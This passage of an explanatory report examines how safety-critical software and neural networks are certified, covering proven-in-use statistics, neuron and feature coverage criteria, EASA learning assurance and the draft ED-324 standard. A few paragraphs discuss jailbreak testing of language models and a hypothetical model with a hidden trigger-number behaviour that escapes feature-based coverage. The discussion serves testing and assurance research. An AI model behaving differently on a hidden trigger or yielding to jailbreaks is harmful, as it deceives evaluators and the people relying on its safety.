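- the software's output depends only on its current input, or engineers can treat it as if it did;
- the software starts each run in a known state;
- the probability of failure stays constant;
- operators detected and recorded every failure, including any hidden by another failure;
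- no unnoticed feature of the surroundings affected the results;
- future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record.

Software that remembers earlier inputs can sometimes meet these conditions. In one example, a controller stores a series of temperatures and acts if they rise too fast. An engineer can divide the controller into a part that calculates the rate of rise and a part that acts when the rate passes a limit. The second part has no memory, so the statistics apply to it.

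Detecting every failure is difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a sensor in a chemical reactor that briefly reports a false rise in temperature. The software should respond by opening a relief valve. If it doesn't, no harm results because the reactor was never too hot, but this still counts as a failure. An operator who records only accidents and shutdowns would miss it.

The condition on inputs is the most open to dispute. The 61508 Association's template requires the new pattern of use to be "similar" to the old one, while Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it be identical. The Ariane 5 rocket shows why the difference matters. Its designers reused navigation software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for a 16-bit variable, in a calculation that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.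 The rocket was lost about 40 seconds into the flight.

Ladkin applies the condition to a company that wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has 100 million failure-free hours for it, more than twice the 46 million required. Because an operating system carries information forward from the moment it starts, he treats each run from start-up to shutdown as a single trial. The input to that trial is the whole sequence of inputs during the run, which is very unlikely to occur twice. He concludes that the company could hardly show that future inputs will match past ones, and that the method is close to infeasible for operating systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 nevertheless describes it as particularly appropriate for them.

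Ladkin's argument is partly too strict. He says that exactly the same input sequences must occur again, but two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing any members. Opinion polls rely on this. His practical objection is stronger, because nobody draws an operating system's past and future workloads at random from a common list, as a pollster can draw people. The third edition of the standard will contain a revised annex on proven-in-use arguments, for which IEC promises new wording, explanations and examples.

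Ladkin and Littlewood say that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, even when all the conditions hold. Assessors usually also need to know the software's internal design, what its developers meant it to do and how well it does that. Ladkin and Littlewood add that knowledge of the internals is "rarely if ever sufficient" on its own either.

### Components without source code

Many safety-critical systems contain commercial software, such as an operating system, whose source code the buyer never sees. The buyer could measure coverage of the object code, but without the supplier's requirements could not tell whether an instruction went unexecuted because a test was missing or because the instruction was part of an unintended function.

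In aviation, the supplier usually provides the missing evidence. DO-178C applies the same objectives to commercial software as to any other software on the aircraft, so companies that sell operating systems for aircraft also sell the supporting evidence, including coverage results. The aircraft maker may not see the code, but someone has examined it, and the authority can ask for the evidence.

NASA is more flexible. Its handbook accepts that projects often cannot achieve 100% MC/DC on VxWorks, a commercial operating system common on spacecraft. They may rely on the vendor's certification and tests and the product's history, if they thoroughly test the functions critical to the mission. For any reused component, NASA also tells projects to compare its new role with its old one, review its known faults and follow the supplier's conditions for safe use. The project remains responsible for the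 risk even when someone else wrote the component.

IEC 61508 offers a route for an existing component that was not developed to the standard and has too little operating history. According to The 61508 Association's template, this route requires a design specification and a review of all the code, so it is little help to a buyer who has no source code. The route also lets the developer remove functions the buyer does not need, disable them, isolate them from the rest of the system, or test extensively to show that they do not interfere. Every existing component must also have a safety manual that states its limits and assumptions and justifies its claims. A component with no evidence to support an assessment cannot be used in a safety-related system.

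Medical device makers have more freedom. IEC 62304 calls such components "software of unknown provenance". For classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs, and must check the supplier's published list of faults for any that could cause harm.

Designers can also limit what a closed component can do. Suppose the landing gear team buys the program that drives the horn's loudspeaker. The team can prevent that program from writing to any other program's memory. It can also add its own monitor, with code short enough to examine fully, that turns on a warning light if the horn should be sounding and no current reaches the loudspeaker. The team still knows nothing about the code it bought, but these measures reduce its need to know.

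### Approval based on observed behaviour

Pilots and medicines can also kill people when they fail, and regulators approve both mainly on observed behaviour. An examiner can inspect a pilot's skill only by watching the pilot fly. US law requires evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works, but does not require the company to know how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of its effect.

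A flight test is only a small part of the evidence about a pilot. To become an airline captain in the United States, a pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, specified training, and passes in written and practical tests. Captains must also pass a medical examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40. Airlines check their pilots repeatedly in simulators, where an examiner can safely test how they handle an engine failure at the worst moment. Airlines also review a new pilot's records from earlier employers and put two pilots in the cockpit.

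1,500 accident-free hours are very weak statistical evidence that a pilot is safe. By the same arithmetic as for software, they show with 95% confidence only that the pilot's accident rate is below one per 500 hours, a rate that would be disastrous for an airline. The experience is valuable because it trains the pilot, and because instructors have seen how thousands of other people with similar training behave, so they know which mistakes are common and which exercises reveal them.

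This knowledge is less useful when someone hides a problem. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He had passed his flying tests, and more of them would not have helped, because his ability to fly was never in doubt. He had concealed from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work. European rules now require a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline.

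Drug regulators also require more than trial results. A company must identify the active substance and its impurities, describe how it makes the drug, and show that every batch meets the same specification. Inspectors visit the factories. Without these controls, a trial would be evidence only about the tablets its patients took. The controls also give the regulator detailed evidence about what the product is, even when nobody can fully explain what it does in the body.

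Drug trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular reaction, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the reaction affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Companies must therefore keep reporting serious side effects after approval, and the FDA can require further studies, new warnings or limits on who may prescribe the drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because a longer trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

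### How far internal evidence follows the harm

Rushby considers it reasonable to make assurance effort proportional to risk, and most software standards do this. Standards for aviation, cars, railways and industrial systems require more white-box evidence at higher risk levels. Those for medical devices do too, although the added evidence is not coverage. Several regimes require little or no coverage at the low end of the scale, as DO-178C does at level D.

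A DO-178C software level reflects only the severity of a failure, but an ASIL also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent an accident. Suppose adaptive cruise control fails to slow a car on a tight exit ramp. The crash could kill someone, but if the analyst judges that the situation is uncommon and that most drivers would brake, the hazard gets no ASIL under ISO 26262. A mistaken judgement about drivers can therefore lead developers to collect less evidence about the code.

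NASA departs from the pattern in a different way, by applying its MC/DC rule equally to every component it classes as safety-critical. Proven-in-use arguments depart from it further, because they allow a component to qualify for a demanding level based on its record in use. Two programs that could do the same harm may therefore need very different amounts of internal evidence.

Pilots are the clearest exception. A captain's mistake can kill as many people as a fault in level A software, yet nobody asks for a description of how the captain makes decisions. One reason is that no such description exists, while a program has source code. Another is that airlines can limit the damage from one pilot's weaknesses by adding a second pilot, who is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Adding a second copy of a program gives less protection, because both copies usually fail together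 when given the same inputs.

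## What could count as covered structure in a neural network

Code coverage reveals little about a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its data. In the landing gear horn, one test can run every statement while reading only one of the 800 entries in the volume table, so it will probably miss the faulty zero at 437 feet.

DO-178C deals with this by letting the developer treat the table as a parameter data item, a file that changes what the software does without changing its object code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) gives configuration tables and databases as examples. The developer must test the program that reads the file and also show that the file is correct and complete. For the horn, someone would compare all 800 entries with the required volumes and find the zero.

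This works only if the developer can verify all the behaviour the file's contents produce. In the volume table, each entry affects the horn at one height, and a requirement determines the entry's correct value.

### One input runs the whole network

A neural network is an extreme case of behaviour stored in data. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In a common design, the neuron passes on this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

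Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each, here called A1 to A3 and B1 to B3:

```
A1 = max(0, 4x + y)      B1 = max(0, 2·A1 - 7·A2 + A3)
A2 = max(0, -2y)         B2 = max(0, 3·A1 + 6·A2 - 5·A3)
A3 = max(0, y - x)       B3 = max(0, -A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3)
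```

A programmer would not write six separate formulas. The usual program is a short loop that reads the weights from a table:

```
for N in Neurons loop
   sum := 0.0;
   for I in Inputs loop
      sum := sum + weight(I, N) * input(I);
   end loop;
   if sum > 0.0 then
      output(N) := sum;
   else
      output(N) := 0.0;
   end if;
end loop;
```

With x = 0 and y = 1, the sums in the first layer are 1, −2 and 1, so the program takes both branches of its only "if" before it reaches the second layer. That decision has a single condition, so this one test gives full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. A network with billions of weights could use the same loop, and one test would still be enough for full coverage.

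In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from aircraft and avionics companies, also point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *DeepXplore* on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for all 15 networks, and one input was enough for most of them.

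Treating the weights as parameter data does not solve the problem. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights of a large network. Requirements don't specify the correct value of each weight, and changing one weight may change the output for many inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues limit their proposal to level D, which requires no structural coverage.

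### Counting active neurons

If running the code is too easy, testers could instead measure which parts of the network respond strongly. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test. If N is the set of neurons and T the set of tests, then

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

The table shows the outputs of the small network for three inputs.

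| Input (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, the first input activates four of the six neurons, for 67% coverage. The second activates the other two, so the two tests together give 100%.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, searches for inputs that raise neuron coverage and also make similar networks disagree. Suppose three networks all classify a picture as a car, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The tool picks one of them at random, say the third, and a neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then changes the picture in small steps to increase

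p₁ + p₂ − λ₁p₃ + λ₂ · out(n)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. When the third network stops agreeing with the others, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has had to label the picture. The tool found thousands of errors this way. In one case, a driving network turned left correctly in one picture but turned right into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

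Comparing networks can find such errors without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without it. With the term, neuron coverage rose by only about one percentage point, and the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. The changed pictures also differed more from the originals, which the researchers counted as greater diversity. But they measured diversity by adding up pixel differences, and a larger change to a picture does not necessarily expose a different fault.

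Better evidence that neuron coverage measures something relevant to the task comes from a network with 268 neurons. Two pictures of the same digit had on average 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for pictures of different digits. A test set with only one digit would therefore tend to leave more neurons inactive than a set with several.

The measure also depends heavily on the threshold. With t at 0.75, ten inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of neurons in the 15 networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites other experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100% coverage, and adds that testers can still find new errors after reaching 100%. A high threshold makes full coverage harder, but *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) points out that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the result. If t is 0.75, a neuron with an output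 of 0.7 counts as inactive, yet the next layer uses that 0.7 in its calculation, whereas an unexecuted statement has no effect on a program's result.

### Finer measures

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, addressed the crude division into active and inactive. They recorded the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divided that range into k equal sections. Their k-multisection coverage is

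KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose B3 ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give B3 an output of 8, so they reach the same one of its ten sections. Two further criteria count neurons whose output goes outside its training range. Neuron boundary coverage counts values beyond either end of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above the upper end. The input (0, 2) would count for both, because it takes B3 to 16.

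Ma and colleagues tested the criteria with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a digit reader with 148 neurons, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images raised coverage of 10,000 sections per neuron from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They took such increases as a sign that higher coverage could mean a better chance of finding defects. But the test set had also doubled in size. Without a comparison set of 10,000 harmless new images, the result does not show how much of the increase came from the network's errors.

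Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons, such as A1 and B1, if

- the sum in A1 changes between negative and non-negative;
- no other sum in A1's layer does so;
- the sum in B1 also changes between negative and non-negative.

One example uses the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The sum in A1 falls from 0.4 to −1, and the sum in B1 falls from 0.8 to −14. Both change sign while the sums in A2 and A3 do not, so the pair counts as covered.

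However, A1 did not cause the change in B1. A2's output rose from 0 to 2, and B1 multiplies it by −7, which accounts for the whole −14. If A2 had stayed at 0, the sum in B1 would have fallen only to 0, which does not count as a change of sign. In ordinary MC/DC, the other conditions must stay the same or have no effect on the outcome. A neuron can keep its sign and still have a large effect, so this version does not reliably show that one neuron independently affects another.

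Sun and colleagues recognised that signs alone don't capture everything a network does, so they added three criteria that also use changes in value. When the input changes from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), for example, no sum in the first layer changes sign, but the sum in B3 falls from 8 to −0.5.

Another approach is to cover combinations of active neurons. For each combination, the small network reduces to linear formulas. For example, when A1 and A3 are active and A2 is not, the sum in B3 is 8y − 13x. Covering every combination is therefore similar to covering every path through a program, and it has the same difficulty. A network with m neurons has up to 2ᵐ combinations, so a digit reader with 268 neurons has up to about 5 × 10⁸⁰.

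Some combinations are impossible. A2 is active only if y is negative, and A3 only if x is less than y. If both are active, x and y are both negative, so A1 cannot be active. This is easy to see with three neurons, but in a large network a tester would often not know whether an uncovered combination needs another test or can never occur.

Ma and colleagues tried a simpler version that records only the most active neuron in each layer. For two large image classifiers, 5,000 test pictures produced 4,999 different patterns, so counting patterns was little more than counting pictures.

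Surprise adequacy measures how different a test's activations are from those in the training data, without dividing the network into parts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two versions, one based on how likely the activations would be in the training data and the other on their distance from the training activations. If the small network's training data contained only (0, 1), the activations for (0.1, 0.5) would be at a distance of 5.4, and those for (0, −1) at 12.6. To turn surprise into coverage, a tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs raises this coverage, but an interval that no test reached does not correspond to any part of the network that an engineer could inspect.

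### Whether neural coverage finds faults

Research on image classifiers soon cast doubt on these measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* found in 2019 that higher coverage was only weakly associated with a network's robustness to adversarial changes. The next year, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more skewed predictions. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites their doubt that higher neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests.

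*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults each test set found and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. The distance version of surprise had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any of the networks or datasets. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) examined coverage for the more modest task of choosing which tests to run first and found it neither effective nor efficient.

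These results are more discouraging than those for ordinary code. Coverage of Java programs also predicted faults poorly among test suites of equal size, but developers could still use a coverage gap to find untested code and read it. The studies of neural networks give little reason to think that examining inactive neurons would help find faults.

### Coverage of language models

Coverage is harder to define for language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produce a separate set of activations for each one. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) had to decide which intermediate numbers to count as neurons and how to combine each neuron's values across a text. They averaged the values over all the text's tokens. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a neuron that responds strongly to one word in a long passage may have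 a low average.

The study tested seven criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It excluded some others because of the computation they require. These include criteria based on combinations or paths, for which the computation grows exponentially, and the adaptation of MC/DC, which has to compare every test with every other.

Their main experiment included the control that the study of digit readers lacked. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that changed the model's answer and one that did not. For example, in a task of deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. If coverage detects errors, the harmful changes should raise it much more than the harmless ones.

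The difference between harmful and harmless changes averaged only about 0.3 percentage points. In the models that generate text one token at a time, as today's chatbots do, harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 points and harmful ones by 22.1. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so harmful changes probably have some extra effect, but nearly all the increase came from the inputs being new.

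Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it rose as the inputs became more spread out, and in 30 it rose as the categories became more balanced. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced only 3 to 5% more. Ren and colleagues conclude that current criteria can help assess simple diversity but are largely a placebo for revealing adversarial errors. The models they tested are small by 2026 standards, and misspellings that change an answer are only one kind of failure, so a criterion might do better on others.

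Much safety testing of language models concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes three requirements for a coverage criterion used in this testing. The criterion should reflect the variety of the tests without rewarding redundant ones, respond to prompts that attack the model, and work consistently across models.

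Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, designed criteria with similar aims. They gave a model 100 harmful prompts and recorded its activations in the middle layers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to extract 64 directions. They treat each direction v as a safety concept. For a new prompt x, the strength of concept j is

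fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector and μ is the average for the 100 prompts. Their simplest criterion is the share of concepts whose strength exceeds a threshold for at least one test. Others count pairs of concepts that occur together, or groups of similar prompts that the tests reach.

The experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised scores on the older neuron criteria by an average of 21.6% on one benchmark and 43.3% on another. A tester could therefore improve the score of a jailbreak test by adding requests unrelated to safety. On the first benchmark, the same addition raised scores on the new criteria by only 0.8%. Scores on the new criteria rose when 100 harmful prompts covered more types of harm, which suggests that these criteria measure relevant variety.

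This is a clear improvement for comparing sets of jailbreak prompts, but tests could reach full coverage without exploring everything dangerous in the model. The 64 directions come from 100 prompts that somebody chose. If none of those prompts involves a certain kind of harm, the directions may not represent it, and tests that omit it could still reach 100%. The directions also have no human labels, so a tester who finds that direction 41 is uncovered does not know what it represents and would have to search for prompts that activate it.

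### Features that people can read

Code coverage is informative because engineers can read the code that the tests missed and look for the requirement behind it. By contrast, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained network as a complicated arithmetic expression whose weights do not trace to any requirement.

If the tests never activate neuron A2, an engineer cannot tell from its weights which requirement needs another test, or whether A2 should be there. The engineer can only search for an input that activates it. Like other structural testing, this search does not provide the correct output for that input. DeepXplore takes the expected output from other networks, which may have learned the same mistake.

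A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, have looked for more meaningful units. One of the main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and can often label one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

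Reliable feature labels would make a coverage gap much more useful. Suppose a model has a feature for questions about drug doses and no safety test activates it. An evaluator would know which prompts to add and could write a requirement for how the model should answer them, as avionics engineers do when a coverage gap reveals a missing requirement.

Researchers have begun to measure coverage this way, though not for certification. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses it to create more varied data, defining coverage as the share of task-relevant features that the data activate. The paper proves that this measure is exact, whereas one based on clusters of ordinary activations is only an approximation. But the proof follows directly from defining coverage in terms of the dictionary's features, so it does not show that the dictionary includes everything the model can do.

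It is also unclear how to interpret a feature that the tests miss. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that thousands of prompts activated more than 99% of the features in the first layer of some models. The share was lower in deeper layers, partly because some features are very rare or effectively dead. An uncovered feature may therefore mean that a test is missing or that the dictionary contains a useless entry. To identify which features relate to a topic, the paper discards those that fewer than 20 prompts activate, because there is too little evidence about what they represent. In certification, those features would be among the most important to investigate.

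Measured coverage also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger one may divide a feature for medical questions into features for doses, symptoms and surgery, and the same tests could then cover a smaller share. MC/DC coverage similarly depends on how a programmer arranges the code, but engineers measure it on the program that the aircraft runs. The dictionary is a separate description of the model, so somebody has to show that it is accurate.

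Aviation researchers disagree about whether to pursue this kind of evidence. Vidot and colleagues think that explanations of a network could add the necessary confidence when a function is highly critical. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, treat the network as a black box. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly to certify individually, and that allowing only interpretable ones would give up performance that could improve safety. They accept that explanations help with development and failure investigation, but consider them unnecessary for certification, where the performance of the whole system is what matters.

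Their position is more convincing for some functions than for others. In their example, failing to detect a runway is a major failure, so its probability must be below 1 in 10,000 per approach. Demonstrating this would take about 46,000 failure-free approaches, which is feasible in simulation if the simulator is realistic. Their table of hazards also includes catastrophic failures with a limit of 1 in a billion per approach, which is far too low to demonstrate by testing.

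Unintended functions are the hardest problem for coverage based on features. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations that a chosen collection of texts produces. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that it recovers concepts less reliably when they are absent or extremely rare in those activations than when they are common. Suppose that a language model, like the horn program with its hidden branch, behaves normally except when a prompt contains one particular number. If that number does not occur in the collection, the dictionary may have no feature for it, and tests could activate every feature without revealing the gap. The horn program's branch appears in the source code, so the coverage tool includes it in the total even if it has never run. Some researchers train specialised autoencoders that give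 more weight to rare or risky material, but they need to know in advance what material to include.

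## How aviation regulators propose to approve machine-learned components

Because one input can run all of a neural network's code, regulators need evidence other than structural coverage that a trained component is safe. EASA proposes learning assurance, in which the developer documents and checks the data, the training and the trained model until there is adequate confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and that the component meets its requirements. The component must also generalise, which means performing about as well on new inputs as on those used in development.

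EASA set out the details in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The AI levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from software levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can act while a person supervises and can override it, and a Level 3 system has full authority. The paper isn't law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects until it has rules.

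### Operating domain and data

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean turned the V into a W for neural networks by adding steps for data and training.

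The company first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. For the runway finder, this would include the distance to the runway, the aircraft's height, the time of day, the visibility, and properties of the camera, such as the blur caused by vibration. Experts then check whether the list is complete and the ranges are right.

The next requirements cover the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and protection against corruption, and how completely the data represent the domain. In this case, a label might give the position of the runway's corners in a picture, and a wrongly marked corner would train the network on an error. The company must be able to trace every data set back to its source through each change made to it. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, so part of the tracing is done on the data instead.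 As under DO-178C, derived requirements go to the engineers responsible for safety.

One way to check completeness is to divide each condition into intervals and count the pictures in each combination of intervals. Five conditions with ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations, and a company could probably collect pictures for all of them. Twenty conditions give 10²⁰, which is too many to cover. EASA accepts that nobody can list every background a picture might have, and expects the completeness assessment to need a lot of expert judgement.

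This is also a kind of coverage, but it measures the inputs instead of the program's structure. It can miss a fault that depends on a condition nobody thought to list. Suppose the people labelling the pictures misplaced the corners of every runway with a certain painted marking. The network may learn to misplace those corners too. If the marking is not a listed condition, the company can have pictures for every combination of listed conditions and see no gap in coverage.

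The company then divides the data into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. It keeps the test set for the final check. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data with the other two, and should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where necessary.

If the company changes the model after seeing its test results, it may need a new test set. Otherwise it could choose a model that was merely lucky. For example, if 20 models each had a true error rate of 1% and were tested on 1,000 pictures, they would make about ten errors each on average. If their errors were independent, the best model would typically make only about five, and a company that reported its score would understate the error rate by half.

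### Training records and generalisation bounds

Before training, the company records which type of model it will use, how it will train the model and what performance it expects. Afterwards, it keeps the training curves, which show how the error fell, and the results on the validation set. It must also show that training is reproducible and stable. If replacing a few training pictures or starting from different random weights produced a very different network, one good result would be weak evidence that the method works.

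EASA also requires a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the model's error in development and its error in service. Such a bound holds only with a stated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, one well-known version is

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns that type of model could fit.

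For a simple type of model with d = 1,000 and a million training examples, the gap is below about 9 percentage points with 99% confidence. If d is a million, the limit rises to 83 points, which is almost uninformative. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such bounds are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

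The alternative is to use the test results to calculate a bound on the error rate that does not depend on how complex the model is. By a standard statistical result, 10,000 independent test images support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the error rate in service is at most 1.5 percentage points above the test error rate. Reducing that margin to 0.1 percentage points requires 2.3 million images.

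This is a black-box calculation and, like operating history, is valid only if pictures in service come from the same distribution as the test pictures. Much of the rest of learning assurance helps to justify that assumption. The domain definition specifies what the inputs should be, and the data requirements make the test set resemble them. EASA also requires monitoring in service to detect inputs from outside the domain, and does not yet accept models that keep learning in operation.

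### Robustness and the deployed model

The company also tests the trained model against its requirements and checks that the tests cover all of them. EASA's objectives for verifying a trained model include two further groups of tests instead of a measure of how well the tests cover the model's neurons.

Stability tests take ordinary and extreme inputs and add disturbances that the company expects in service, such as sensor noise. Robustness tests use adverse conditions such as snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. The adversarial tests are an exception to the usual avionics rule that tests come from requirements. Formal methods can help with robustness, but EASA says that so far they seem limited to local results. For example, a proof might show that no small change to one picture would move the predicted runway by more than a metre, but it would not apply to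 other pictures.

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer, perhaps with less precise arithmetic, so the model that flies differs slightly from the one that passed these tests. The company has to identify each conversion, set in advance how far the outputs may differ, and run the test set again on the converted model. It also has to verify that the conversion preserved properties such as stability. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees are not lost in the conversion.

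The software that runs the model still has to meet DO-178C or an equivalent. Graphics processors, which many networks need, raise problems that existing hardware guidance does not cover.

Most of this evidence concerns how the developer built the model. EASA says the aim is to open the "AI black box" as much as practicable, and asks for explanations that help engineers and investigators understand the model's results. It accepts that this will not always be possible, in which case the developer has to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

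Developers still have to work out many of the methods for themselves. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets high-level objectives but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Because some of the harder objectives lack accepted methods, EASA will not at first approve learned components that contain items at level A or B, the two most critical levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the most critical level allowed is D.

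### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people.

Comments on EASA's first AI proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft certification. EASA had planned to publish it in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*,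 but had not done so by September.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to two more difficult kinds of system: those that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, including ones with no person present during the operation.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

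DO-178C became usable worldwide because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic recognised the same document. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International are trying to create a similarly shared standard for machine learning, which will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. They formed a joint committee in 2019, with members from companies, regulators and universities.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the committee presented at an FAA meeting, the first issue of the draft standard covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. Training must end before the model enters service. Developers cannot use the standard for a learned component that the safety assessment puts above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus, has not agreed on initial guidance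 for levels A and B.

Level C software needs only statement coverage within a component, so the level C ceiling lets the committee postpone deciding what could replace decision coverage and MC/DC for a neural network.

The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE held its own consultation that August and September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's annual report, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). It still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked cases to follow in mid-2027. The committee has promised a second issue that will cover more techniques.

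The delay matters to EASA because it wants the standard to support its new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues list EASA's conditions for recognising ED-324. The standard must apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover learned components from end to end, and reflect what a wide range of companies do.

### A neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

The FAA has started from individual products instead of general rules. A company describes what it wants to certify, then agrees with the FAA on a means of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and two colleagues describe one such case, though one of the three works for the company involved, Collins Aerospace.

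Collins had a function that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. The usual algorithm needs a lot of computing, so the company replaced it with a small neural network. It chose this function because the stakes are low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is level D.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards and sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only one part of a larger piece of software.

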